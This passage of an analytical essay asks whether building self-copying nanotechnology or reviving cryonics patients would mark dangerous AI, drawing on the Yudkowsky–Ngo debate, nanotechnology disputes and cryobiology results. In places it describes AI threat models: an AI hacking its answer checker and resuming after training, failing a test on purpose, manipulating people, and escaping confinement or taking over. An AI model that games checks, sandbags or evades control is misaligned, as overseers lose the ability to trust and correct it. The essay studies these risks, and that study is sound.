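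Ngo thought human help of this kind might let less general AIs achieve quite a lot. Yudkowsky responded by asking how much of the difficult thinking the AI would still have to do. He said he could easily write a program whose only output was an instruction to Ngo to save the world, and it would be perfectly safe because Ngo would have to do all the work.

### Superhuman mathematics without real-world goals

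Ngo's second objection was that an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than any human without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky first replied that Ngo was probably underestimating how much different abilities have in common. People prove theorems with brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with other people. Yudkowsky said that if Ngo knew how people reuse those abilities to do mathematics, he would find it more plausible that learning mathematics could lead back to the ability to make handaxes and manipulate people.

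Yudkowsky then conceded that a shallow system might be able to prove the ABC conjecture. The conjecture says, roughly, that when two whole numbers with no common factor add up to a third, the third is rarely much larger than the product of all the different primes that divide any of them. The system would learn a huge number of patterns through self-play, as game-playing AIs do, and make up for its shallow understanding with a large memory and a very long search. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his model of intelligence ruled it out. The search would need direction, since mathematicians prove smaller theorems on the way to bigger ones, but he thought an outer program might provide this direction without being able to reflect on itself.

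Ngo had in mind a stronger AI, one that understood mathematics more deeply than people do but perhaps understood nothing else. Yudkowsky did not concede that. He also denied that proving the conjecture would be much like solving alignment or doing science in general. He and Ngo agreed that people have to understand and judge the answers in science, while a computer can check a formal proof. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and usually think of experiments to distinguish between them, which is already a kind of planning.

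An AI could also be limited to analysing observations it had no part in producing, such as a file of results from a particle collider. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than mathematics but maybe less dangerous than science with experiments. He again said he knew of no pivotal act that needed only this ability.

In terms of the earlier formula, f for a theorem prover can be the program that checks proofs. That program doesn't represent people or the physical world, so an AI might run an enormous search for proofs and learn very little about how to escape. The concession means that, even on Yudkowsky's view, completing a task that is extremely difficult for humanity doesn't necessarily imply dangerous competence. If a general-purpose model succeeded, we still wouldn't know whether a system that knew only mathematics could have done the same.

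### Why humans seek power

In his third objection, Ngo suggested that people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things they evolved to do, such as taking over a tribe. But evolution did very little to make human brains good at science. He concluded that it should be much easier to build an AI as good as Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world.

He gave a further reason why people turned out so general, which he called the genomic bottleneck. Our genes can't pass on most of what our parents knew, so each of us has to learn it again, and this favours brains that can learn almost anything. Developers don't have to put AIs through the same process, because an AI can keep what it learned in earlier training.

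Yudkowsky agreed about the bottleneck and, "in a certain broad sense", that an AI able to do science might be easier to build than one able to take over the world. He thought Ngo would still overestimate how far anyone could push the first ability without getting the second. He also rejected the idea that people want to take over the world *only* because of evolution, and Ngo said he didn't believe that either. Yudkowsky objected that removing five reasons for something to go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain.

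He gave the human example of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped develop the theory of utility functions, which describe an agent's preferences with numbers. Von Neumann also thought about politics and his own preferences. But he had the evolved drives that Ngo had just described, so his example can't show what a scientist without them would be like.

Ngo pointed out the opposite bias to the one Yudkowsky had accused him of, which is that we tend to lump different human abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. Later that month, Ngo wrote in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AIs had solved several of the field's "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had expected. That record counts in his favour,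 but Yudkowsky noted in the later conversation that driving had turned out to be harder for shallow methods than people expected, even though Go had turned out to be easier.

### The AI's aims

Ngo's account of human ambition is relevant to premise 5 as well as to ability. If an AI doesn't inherit a desire for power, it needs some other reason to seek it. Bensinger relies on instrumental convergence, the idea, which he takes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that many different final aims give an agent reasons to stay in existence and acquire resources. He adds that his argument requires a stronger claim, that for most aims the AI would kill everyone if it saw an easy and reliable way to do so. The AI only has to steer towards outcomes of some kind. It doesn't have to be conscious, have a single stable goal or even have a model of itself.

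Developers would try to give the AI good aims. Gillen and Barnett argue that training on behaviour is too imprecise for this, because different combinations of aims and beliefs can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an AI is learning to solve puzzles and finds a way to hack the program that checks its answers. Its developers penalise the hacking until it stops. They may have taught it not to want to hack the checker, or they may have taught it, falsely, that hacking doesn't work. In the second case, it may start hacking again if it later learns the truth, perhaps during a long research project.

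Ngo was more hopeful. He thought that if developers rewarded obedience across a large amount of data, an AI might come to value it about as strongly as people value survival. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strongly as people explicitly try to maximise their genetic fitness, which evolution selected for but almost nobody cares about. Ngo answered that our ancestors couldn't understand the concept of genetic fitness. An AI trained on a great deal of human writing presumably could understand obedience, so the comparison with evolution may be too pessimistic.

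An AI might build the nanotechnology because it wanted to do what its operators asked, or because cooperating served some other aim for now, so completing a marker task can't settle this disagreement.

### Why the subject matters

Yudkowsky's order of subjects depends on both how difficult the work is and what an AI has to think about to do it. He said an intellectual problem is dangerous when solving it requires a powerful mind to think about a domain where it can then easily find dangerous strategies. The table lists his 2021 judgements in order, along with the part of the world that f has to cover for each.

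| Subject | Yudkowsky's judgement | What the AI has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Perhaps possible at a superhuman level without dangerous generality | Whether a proof passes the checker |
| Data that others collected | More dangerous than mathematics, maybe less than active science | One part of the physical world |
| Engineering nanosystems | Lethally dangerous | Matter, and the effects of its own designs |
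| Writing AI code, or modelling human psychology in great detail | More dangerous still | Other AIs and possibly itself, or people |

An AI that models people in detail already has much of what it needs to manipulate them, and one that writes AI code might improve itself or build a successor. When Ngo proposed that an AI could produce arguments strong enough to convince world leaders to slow down, Yudkowsky called superhuman manipulation just about the worst domain to try to align. Nanotechnology is dangerous for a different reason. An AI that designed it might know little about people, but its product could be a weapon that worked without the AI persuading anyone.

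The test therefore needs to specify a subject as well as a level of difficulty. If a task in pure mathematics and a task in persuasion would each take humanity fifty years, success at the persuasion task would be much stronger evidence of dangerous competence. A task can also lead into more than one subject. An AI that began by working on molecules might need better software, write some, and end up doing AI research. For this reason, Yudkowsky expected the first workable approach to alignment to consist mostly of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics that the job didn't require. In 2025, MIRI drew up its own list of risky subjects.

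An AI trained on most of the internet would have read about psychology and programming before it designed any molecules, so it is not clear that anyone could keep those subjects separate from molecular design.

### Which premises evidence can check

Chemistry, cryobiology and medicine are most useful for checking premises 1 and 2, because they show how much of the route to nanotechnology, a revived patient or a cure people already know, and what kinds of obstacles are left. If most of the remaining work is prediction that specialised software could learn to do from existing data, the task needs less flexible search than it seems to. If researchers keep running into unexpected problems, the argument from hard tasks is stronger.

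Premise 3 needs evidence from AI systems themselves. Researchers could compare an AI's scientific ability with its ability to break into computers or persuade people. But a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because companies train the same models on all of these subjects, and an AI might be good at each one only because it had practised each one. A better experiment would train an AI heavily on one subject and measure how much it improved at others it had not practised.

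Tests and real incidents can check premise 4 more directly, by showing whether an AI can escape a computer system meant to confine it. Neither requires a marker task, and if an AI escaped without being able to build nanotechnology, that marker would come too late. Incidents also provide some evidence about premise 5, especially when an AI does something nobody asked for, but investigators would still have to work out whether it was pursuing its own aim or pursuing its operators' goal in a way they didn't want.

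## Nanotechnology as a marker: what chemistry and engineering show

Eric Drexler, the engineer whose designs Yudkowsky had in mind, has been describing molecular machines since the 1980s. According to the encyclopedia article *K. Eric Drexler*, he proposed a nanoscale "assembler" that could build a copy of itself and other things of arbitrary complexity. Some readers took this to mean a machine that could make anything. Drexler rejected that reading in an interview for GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, saying that his proposal does not include a "universal assembler".

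He describes something closer to a factory, the size of a desktop machine or larger, that people could program to make many different products from common elements such as carbon, oxygen and silicon. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of scientists who tried to develop one, expected to feed it simple molecules such as natural gas or propane. It would also need electricity and cooling.

### What someone would have to build

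Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid or gas and letting them collide at random. Drexler's machines would instead hold reactive molecules and push them together at chosen places, a process called mechanosynthesis. The parts that hold the molecules must be stiff, because heat makes everything jiggle at this scale and a floppy arm would miss its target.

For this reason the Collaboration wanted to build with diamondoid materials. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) points out that most chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons. Supporters of Drexler's ideas use it more broadly, for almost any strong, stiff material, including sapphire. A commenter on the review explained that if an engineer gave up stiffness, each step would succeed only some of the time and the machine would need systems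 for repair and recycling, which would make it much more like a living cell.

In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2015) recorded, Drexler suggested that early devices, something like living cells, could guide the bonding of biological molecules or other well-defined building blocks. People would use those devices to build more capable ones and eventually factories that work in dry conditions and make hard materials. The alternative is to skip biology and build directly with a scanning probe, an instrument whose tip is fine enough to sense and push single atoms.

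On either route, much work remains between a design and a working device. In a *Whole Earth Review* debate about Drexler's ideas (Garfinkel, Drexler and Levy, 1990), Simson Garfinkel, a journalist with a degree in chemistry, described a study group whose handouts were drawings of atoms arranged into tiny gears and bearings. Such a drawing could be right about the physics without showing anyone how to make the gear.

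One working device is also a long way from a system that copies itself, which has to make every one of its own parts, including the parts that make parts. Suppose it has N parts and misplaces each with probability e. Then:

P(perfect copy) = (1 − e)^N

If a self-copying machine has a million parts and an error rate of one in ten thousand, each copy contains about 100 mistakes and almost none is perfect. To make a perfect copy half the time, the machine would need an error rate below about 7 in 10 million. Living cells manage with worse odds because they correct and tolerate mistakes. Engineers could try to do the same, but the machine would then have to copy its repair equipment too.

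Ben Snodin, who has a relevant PhD and studied the subject full-time for about nine months, distinguishes three levels of achievement. The lowest is any system of atomically precise machinery that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful products. We know this is possible because ribosomes, the structures in cells that join amino acids into proteins, already do it. The middle level is a highly complex system with very stiff parts that works in a vacuum and performs many operations per second. The highest is a system that can make a wide range of excellent products for at most $1,000 per kilogram, with each kilogram of machinery making a kilogram of product within three days. Snodin uses "advanced nanotechnology" for any technology based on nanoscale machinery that roughly matches the highest level, whether or not it works the way Drexler imagined.

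These differences affect what counts as passing the six-month test. If an AI built a self-copying machine weighing a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and the machinery doubled every three days, it would need about 50 doublings, or 150 days, to reach a kilogram. An AI that has to deliver a kilogram by the deadline must therefore finish the first machine within about a month, while one that only has to deliver a single machine has the full six months.

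### The dispute over whether it is possible

Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, which are football-shaped carbon molecules. Smalley argued in 2001 that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky. They would be too fat because they would themselves be made of atoms, and too few fingers would fit around a chemical reaction to control every atom involved. They would be too sticky because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

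Drexler and Smalley debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, and neither persuaded the other. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes assemble molecules without them. Smalley replied that controlling a reaction takes a large, carefully arranged group of atoms around it. His conclusion, which appears in *Grey goo is unlikely*, was that "you need something very much like an enzyme." He added that enzymes work in water, so an assembler that relied on them could not make the many materials that water would spoil. Drexler said his factories would not use enzymes, because machinery in a dry environment would do the positioning.

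Ribosomes are good evidence against the claim that no machine can assemble molecules precisely, but they are a much weaker answer to Smalley's question about dry machines, because no ribosome has made diamond. Smalley showed that building a dry machine would require solving a problem Drexler had not solved in detail, but he did not show that every possible dry machine would fail.

A committee of the US National Academies took a similar position in 2006, in a review that Congress had requested. It accepted that people could do theoretical calculations about such systems, but thought nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions the systems could carry out, or their error rates, speed and efficiency. It recommended funding experiments that could be connected to the theory. The committee did not conclude that Drexler was wrong, but it gave no support for treating his designs as nearly finished.

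*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, whose author admits to knowing little physics, argues more generally that the space of possible designs is so large that something with similar practical effects probably exists. An objection to one material or one kind of arm still leaves countless others. That seems right, but the existence of a design doesn't show that it can be found and built, which is what the six-month test is about.

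In 2022, Snodin estimated a 50% chance that the middle level is physically possible, a 5% to 25% chance for the highest level, and a 20% to 70% chance for his broader category of advanced nanotechnology. If advanced nanotechnology is possible, his median date for its arrival was about 2110, a number he called "very made up". He thought researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years.

He also estimated the chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 with help from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did:

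16% × 50% × 40% ≈ 3%

The 16% is the chance of such AI by 2040, the 50% is the chance that the technology is possible, and the 40% is the chance that it would then follow before 2040. Many people would now put the first number much higher. If it were 80%, multiplying the three would give 16%, and the main doubts would be about the chemistry and how quickly AI could deal with it.

### What happened when people tried

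In work published in 1990, IBM researchers used a scanning probe to spell the company's initials in xenon atoms. In 2003, another team moved selected silicon atoms on a silicon surface using only mechanical force. Chemists have also built "nanocars" with buckyball wheels, which reached 300 nanometres per hour in a race. A British team made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule and puts it down elsewhere, driven by chemical changes, such as changes in acidity, rather than mechanical force.

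These devices exist, but none is close to being a factory. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who works with scanning probes, told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used the probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Researchers mostly push, pull or slide atoms across a surface. Routinely picking an atom up and dropping it again is much more complicated.

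The most direct attempt at Drexler's goal was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to build complex structures, run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to complete the first three steps by 2023 and have factories on sale by 2030.

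One paper is about placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool is a small diamondoid cage that holds the pair with two germanium atoms. titotal compares using it to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and ripping your hand away. In the simulations, the carbon pair bonded to the surface easily, releasing about 3 electronvolts, a unit suited to the energies of single chemical bonds. Pulling the tool away required about 5. The carbon could also come back up with the tool, and that outcome had lower energy than leaving it on the surface. In simulations of the atoms' motion, the germanium tool failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time.

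The Collaboration later reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a better simulation. titotal found this surprising but wasn't sure how to judge it. The two methods of prediction thus gave success rates of 20% and 100% for one of the simplest steps in the plan. The simulations also suggested that two of these tools would fuse if their tips met, and that a tool could ruin itself by pulling hydrogen off its neighbour. This is a form of Smalley's sticky-finger problem, but one that engineers could calculate.

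As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the Collaboration's list was theoretical or computational. Moriarty led its only experimental team. He had criticised the idea in a 2004 debate and then agreed to try it. His team spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images. On silicon, experimenters can repair a damaged tip by pushing it into the surface or applying a voltage. Diamond is too hard for that, so they have to move the tip to a metal sample for repair and then back. The team gave up on diamond and switched to silicon, where they flipped a tiny mechanical switch.

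This is fairly good evidence for the premise that nobody can write down the steps in advance. The Collaboration had a plan, competent theorists and years of calculations, but the experiments stopped because it was hard to keep a microscope tip in good condition. It is also some evidence that the obstacles are diverse, because the theorists' problem was about energy and the experimenters' was about maintenance. It is weaker evidence about how clever an AI would have to be, since patience and a better microscope might have helped more than exceptional intelligence.

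The evidence is also thin, partly because little research has been done, as with rare diseases that nobody has paid to study. One small team worked on diamond for ten months, and the Collaboration had much less money than it wanted. titotal found little published work on the subject after 2013, although a commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* on the forum LessWrong had heard of two or three private companies pursuing it.

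titotal's guess was that at the rate of research in 2023, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it ever came. Optimists have done badly at such guesses. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that Drexler had been giving a rough date of 2015, and that he himself would say "no later than 2010". Yudkowsky replied to the 2023 review that he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of a known way to build diamond lattices mechanically. That answers an objection to diamond, but it leaves the general problem of building a first machine where it was.

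### Where AI has made the most progress

AI has helped much more with the biological route. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the chain. Designers start with a job they want done and need to find a chain that will do it.

Proteins are often designed to bind to a chosen target protein. With older design methods, often fewer than one candidate in a hundred worked, so laboratories had to screen thousands. In 2023 Joseph Watson and colleagues described RFdiffusion, which generates protein structures much as image generators make pictures. They tested fewer than 100 designs against each of five targets, and 19% worked. In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported success rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target, for a system called BindCraft. The same year, Anna Lauko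 and colleagues reported designed enzymes that carry out a reaction with several steps, which is harder than binding because the protein has to handle each intermediate stage.

These rates strongly affect how many designs a laboratory has to test. Suppose a molecular machine needs 20 different protein parts, and the designer wants a 98% chance of finding at least one working version of every one. If 1% of designs work, the laboratory has to test about 690 versions of each part. If 50% work, it has to test only 10, and it can test them all at the same time. A better design program therefore saves a great deal of labour and might save whole rounds of redesign.

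But the calculation assumes that parts which work separately will work together. A protein that sticks to its target does only one job, in water. A general-purpose machine would need parts that move in a set order, a supply of energy, and a way to receive instructions. Snodin noted in 2022 that nobody had yet shown large protein structures positioning molecules for assembly, which is perhaps the first step on Drexler's route. A later step is to move from soft proteins in water to hard materials in dry conditions, and titotal doubted that biological machines would help much with it. They would still have to stop two tools from sticking together, and a wobbly protein might hold a tool less steadily than a computer-controlled probe.

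Proteins are also unusually well suited to machine learning. Biologists had spent decades determining well over 100,000 protein structures by experiment, and AlphaFold learned from the results. No comparable collection exists for mechanosynthesis on diamond. According to Moriarty, one paper was the first to show the diamond surface atom by atom with the kind of microscope his experiments needed.

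### Each tool needs an earlier tool

The main objection to the six-month deadline is that an AI can't go straight from a blueprint to a nanofactory, because it needs a tool to build the first machine, and that tool may not exist either. One critic of the pivotal act idea cites Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Pfizer already had a working product and a full production line, but still needed about 15 weeks to make a batch, which it hoped to cut to 8. If each new stage of a plan took eight weeks, only three would fit in six months.

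Yudkowsky's older scenarios also have stages. In one that a commenter quotes under *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a superintelligence works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories, and mixes the proteins they send back to form an artificial ribosome. It uses the ribosome to make second-stage nanotechnology, which makes a third stage, which makes diamondoid nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and his critics agree that there are stages but disagree about how long each one takes.

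If the AI has to make the tools one after another, the total time is:

T = the sum, over all the tools, of (b + k × t)

Here b is the time it takes to build a tool, k is the number of tests that must run in sequence before the tool works, and t is the time per test. Better prediction lowers k, but faster thinking alone doesn't shorten b or t.

In an invented case, an AI must build a chain of ten tools, each of which takes two weeks to build and needs twelve one-week tests. The project lasts 10 × (2 + 12) = 140 weeks. If the AI predicts so well that one test is enough to confirm each tool, the project lasts 10 × (2 + 1) = 30 weeks, which still misses the 26-week deadline. To meet it, the AI would have to find a route with only eight tools or build them faster. Better prediction does reduce the number of tests, but whether that is enough depends on the length of the chain, which nobody knows.

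titotal doubted that prediction could improve that much. The equations of quantum mechanics govern chemistry, but computers can't solve them exactly for anything large, so chemists use approximations. Good simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and an AI might need to run hundreds of them. People also have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. An AI that relied on human laboratories would move at their speed, and one that wanted to replace them would first have to build an automated laboratory, which titotal thought would probably take more than a few years.

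Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thought this missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. He expected them to have plenty of brilliant ideas but was unsure whether they would run short of experimental data or computing power. Nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how much of either the job requires, and such AIs could supply far more than humanity has so far. He therefore guessed a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only a 5% chance that it would be diamondoid. He also thought an automated laboratory might take less than a year, or a couple of years at most, if the AIs had an obedient country working for them.

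| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying diamondoid factory possible in principle? | Maybe 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Is something self-copying and better than ordinary life possible in any material? | 95%, if it is dramatically better and programmable | Above 95%, with no idea how much better |
| Could a million superintelligences build it in a few years? | About 50% | Probably not |

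Kokotajlo and titotal nearly agree that some form of nanotechnology is possible. They disagree mostly about how long it would take to build, and Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his numbers and suspected titotal had too. Kokotajlo's optimistic estimate still allows for years of work, so an AI could miss the six-month deadline by a wide margin even if he is right.

Another commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* tried to isolate the value of pure thought by imagining 10,000 of the smartest human scientists and engineers, who have perfect memories, can't die and have a billion years to think. They can use 10^30 computer operations in total but run effectively no interesting experiments. The commenter was uncertain but gave them perhaps a 40% chance of working out how to build nanotechnology. The computing allowance is generous, since a machine doing 10^18 operations per second, about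 as fast as the best supercomputers of 2023, would need some 30,000 years to use it up.

The commenter's opponent answered that a billion years of thought won't reveal how many fingers somebody is holding behind his back. I don't think the comparison is fair, because known laws determine how carbon atoms behave but not the number of fingers. The immortal scientists would lack computing power more than information. They could limit themselves to designs whose behaviour was easy to calculate, as bridge engineers avoid shapes they can't analyse. But they would have no way to discover a mistake in their approximations, and the germanium tool shows how far apart two reasonable approximations can be. An estimate somewhere below 40%, but not zero, seems more plausible to me.

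The thought experiment also involves a single attempt with almost no feedback. The six-month test is more forgiving because the AI can run experiments, as long as they are quick. The practical question is therefore how many rounds of testing the AI needs and how long each takes, and nobody has measured either for a project like this.

### Why people chose it, and what it can miss

Nanotechnology became the standard example for understandable reasons. Nobody has done it, so an AI couldn't succeed by repeating something it had read. It draws on chemistry, physics, computing and mechanical engineering, so an AI is less likely to manage it with one narrow skill. Success is also easy to check. In 1996, for example, the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, announced a $250,000 prize for a working nanoscale robotic arm that met specific performance requirements.

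The product itself would also be powerful. A cheap factory that could copy itself would let its owner make weapons, or better computers to run more AI, even if the AI that designed the factory was very bad at dealing with people.

For this reason, success would be strong evidence that the AI is dangerous, at least if it did most of the work. Failure is much harder to interpret. If the machines are physically impossible, no AI can build them, however dangerous it is. If they are possible but developing the tools to build them takes at least two years, no AI can meet a shorter deadline.

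Suppose, to pick a number, that there is a 30% chance that six months is long enough for even the most capable AI. A dangerous AI would then fail at least 70% of the time, and a harmless one would fail practically always. Someone who started out thinking that an AI had a 50% chance of being dangerous, and then watched it fail, should still put the chance at 41% or more:

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 41%

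That result offers very little reassurance for such an expensive test, and would offer even less if the AI had a reason to fail on purpose.

Success might also come too late to serve as a warning. Snodin commented under titotal's review that molecular nanotechnology seems very hard and would probably arrive relatively late even if AI were greatly speeding up technology. The commenter who proposed the immortal scientists thought that weaker AIs would make humanity obsolete well before anyone built a superintelligence powerful enough for the question to matter. An AI could also take over without using nanotechnology.

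People who still want to use molecular engineering as a marker could watch for smaller achievements, such as a protein machine that positions molecules for assembly, or a probe that reliably picks up atoms and builds a simple solid object. An AI could reach these earlier, and failing at one would be easier to explain. But each would also require less general ability. BindCraft, for example, is already very good at one part of the job but can't do anything else.

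## Reviving cryonics patients as a marker: what cryobiology shows

To revive a cryonics patient, an AI would have to undo the damage that preservation causes, cure whatever the patient died of, and restore a working brain that still held the patient's memories. A 2022 review, *Cryopreservation of Animals and Cryonics*, lists damage from ice, lack of oxygen, toxic preservatives and thermal stress, and adds that the patient may need new tissue. It asks whether reversing the cause of death would then bring back a person or only produce a "healthy corpse".

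According to the review, each kind of cell, tissue and organ also needs its own preservation procedure, while a cryonics organisation puts the whole body through one. Since people die of many different causes, each patient would also need a separate revival plan. Revival fits Gillen and Barnett's definition of a hard task quite well, because the obstacles are diverse and nobody has encountered most of them yet.

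### Glass instead of ice

Ice does much of the damage in ordinary freezing. Vitrification avoids ice by replacing much of the water in a tissue with cryoprotectants, chemicals that stop crystals from forming. As the tissue cools, the liquid inside it thickens until it becomes a glass at around −130 °C. The molecules in the glass keep the disorderly arrangement of a liquid but hardly move, so the tissue can stay in that state for a very long time.

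Too little cryoprotectant lets ice form, and too much poisons the tissue. Rewarming is harder than cooling because ice can form unless the tissue warms very quickly, and vitrified tissue can crack if it warms unevenly.

The first large organ to survive vitrification, rewarming and transplantation was a rabbit's kidney, in 2002 or 2003. Researchers put it back into the same rabbit and removed the other kidney. *Scientific Justification of Cryonics Practice*, a 2008 defence of cryonics, claims that the kidney worked well enough to keep the rabbit alive indefinitely. The rabbit seemed able to go on living, but the researchers killed it on day 48 to examine the kidney and found a good deal of dead tissue. The whole kidney had been glass for only about eight minutes. A second rabbit given the same treatment died after nine days.

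Repeatable results took another twenty years. In *Vitrification and nanowarming enable long-term organ cryopreservation and life-sustaining kidney transplantation* (2023), Han, Rao and colleagues filled the blood vessels of rat kidneys with cryoprotectant and iron oxide nanoparticles. To avoid ice, their solution had to cool at only 2 °C per minute but warm at about 50 °C per minute. A rapidly alternating magnetic field heated the particles, which warmed the kidneys from the inside at about 72 °C per minute. The team stored kidneys for 1 to 100 days and transplanted five of them into rats that had no other kidney. All five rats survived the 30-day study, although their kidney function took about three weeks to return to normal.

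In *Vitrification and Nanowarming. Is this the Future of Kidney Transplantation* (2023), the Cambridge transplant specialists Hosgood and Nicholson call this a significant step towards organ banks. They note that surgeons normally keep a kidney on ice for less than 24 hours.

Larger organs are more difficult because heat takes time to reach the middle. If an object is L wide and heat spreads through it at a rate α, the time to warm it from the outside is roughly proportional to:

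L² / α

A human brain weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse's, which makes it about 14 times as wide, so it would take about 200 times as long to warm. More concentrated solutions tolerate slower warming, but they are also more toxic. *Physical vitrification and nanowarming at liter-scale CPA volumes* (2025) reports that earlier attempts at volumes of up to 1.5 litres, a little more than a human brain, failed because of ice and fractures. The paper extends nanowarming to the litre scale, but it tests only the physical process, so it can't show whether a living organ of that size would survive. *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year* (Phelan, October 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Minnesota cooled pig kidneys, which are about the size of human ones, to −150 °C with minimal damage to their vital functions.

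All of these teams made progress by adjusting chemicals, pressures and temperatures. None of them had to repair cells molecule by molecule.

### Brain tissue

*Scientific Justification of Cryonics Practice* argues that restoring a brain's structure and physiology should restore consciousness, just as restoring a kidney's should restore its ability to produce urine. This may be right about consciousness, but a revived patient also needs their own memories, and a kidney has nothing comparable to restore.

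*Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026) reports a large improvement on earlier work with adult brain tissue. The researchers vitrified thin slices of mouse brain containing the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and stored them for up to a week. After rewarming, the neurons fired and passed signals across their synapses, the junctions between them. Repeated stimulation also strengthened the synapses, a process neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning.

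The range of workable concentrations was narrow. The team needed a solution of at least 58% strength to prevent ice completely during cooling. At 59%, the slices used about a quarter less oxygen than fresh ones, and at 65% they used less than half as much. Slices soaked in the 59% solution but not deeply cooled did about as badly as the vitrified ones, so most of this harm seems to come from the chemicals.

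When the team raised the concentration gradually in whole brains, as it had for slices, so much water left through the blood vessels that the brains shrank to less than half their normal mass and their synapses stopped responding. The researchers then alternated between the full-strength solution and a much weaker one, and about one attempt in three gave usable tissue. Nobody could have worked out this procedure from the one for slices alone, which is some evidence for the premise that hard tasks keep producing unforeseen obstacles.

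The team did not revive any mice. They cut the rewarmed brains into slices for testing, and such slices deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours. The tests showed that the synapses could still support learning, but not that they retained what the mouse had learned. German and colleagues say that their results have limited implications for cryonics because their mice did not go through the changes that surround an ordinary death.

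Researchers have tested old memories more directly in *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) describes experiments in which worms still showed learned behaviour after vitrification and revival. One of its authors carried out those experiments, and nobody has independently replicated them. The worm has about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain.

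Sözcü's *Beyni 12 yıl boyunca -146°C'de dondurulmuş halde kaldı*, a Turkish newspaper report, covers Gregory Fahy's February 2026 study of brain samples from a cryonics patient, the scientist L. Stephen Coles. Coles's brain had been stored at −146 °C for 12 years. When Fahy warmed and rehydrated the samples, many of the cell structures returned to something like their earlier form. Experts quoted in the report warn that this doesn't mean Coles's memory or consciousness could return.

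### Whether the memories are still there

Writers on cryonics distinguish brain damage that leaves the original structure recoverable from damage that doesn't, much as a torn letter can be pieced together but a burned one can't once its ashes are stirred. Information-theoretic death happens when the structures that held a person's memories and personality are so badly disrupted that no technology, however advanced, could work out what they were. A person can be legally dead for some time before this happens.

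More precisely, let D(X) be the state in which a brain X ends up after dying and preservation. Suppose that two brains with different memories, A and B, would end up in the same state:

D(A) = D(B)

Nobody could then tell from the result which brain it had been. According to *Revival of Alcor Patients*, reconstructing a damaged brain takes more and more computing power as the damage increases, until the data become "inherently ambiguous". A more capable AI could rescue patients closer to that point but not beyond it.

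Some evidence suggests that long-term memories are stored in lasting structures and don't depend on continuous activity. *Structural brain preservation* (2024) cites operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, with little effect on long-term memory or personality. Avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold have also kept their memories. Both groups show that a brain can stop working and later recover, although neither spent years in storage.

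Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed neuroscientists about preserved brains. They received 312 responses, 230 of them complete, from researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and people who had presented at a computational neuroscience conference. The response rates for the two groups were only 12.1% and 7.3%. They asked respondents how likely it was that a brain successfully preserved with chemical fixatives and deep cooling would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

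Because "at least some" memories could mean very few, the survey also covered whole brain emulation, a digital version of a brain that behaves indistinguishably from the original. Respondents gave a median probability of 40% that a preserved brain would theoretically be enough to make one, and 62% if scientists had also recorded the activity of that brain's cells.

The figure for doctors comes from an October 2025 survey of 334 US physicians, reported in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026). The doctors imagined a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose scans and biopsies showed a brain intact down to the synapses. They then estimated the probability that the brain still held a significant amount of the information behind long-term memory and personality, so that it "may be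 technologically possible to revive this patient" at some point, however far off. The median estimate was 25.5%.

The doctors' 25% figure was their estimate of the chance that revival might remain possible, not the chance that anyone would ever achieve it. When asked more generally whether preservation could allow some form of revival, 27.9% found the idea plausible and 47.0% found it implausible.

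Both surveys also assumed excellent preservation. Cryonics organisations have to wait until the heart has stopped and someone has declared the patient dead. By then, brain cells have started to break down and clots may keep the cryoprotectant from reaching parts of the brain. The estimates for most real patients should therefore be lower. The same three researchers ran both surveys, and one of them works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has a stake in the subject.

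### What an AI would have to build

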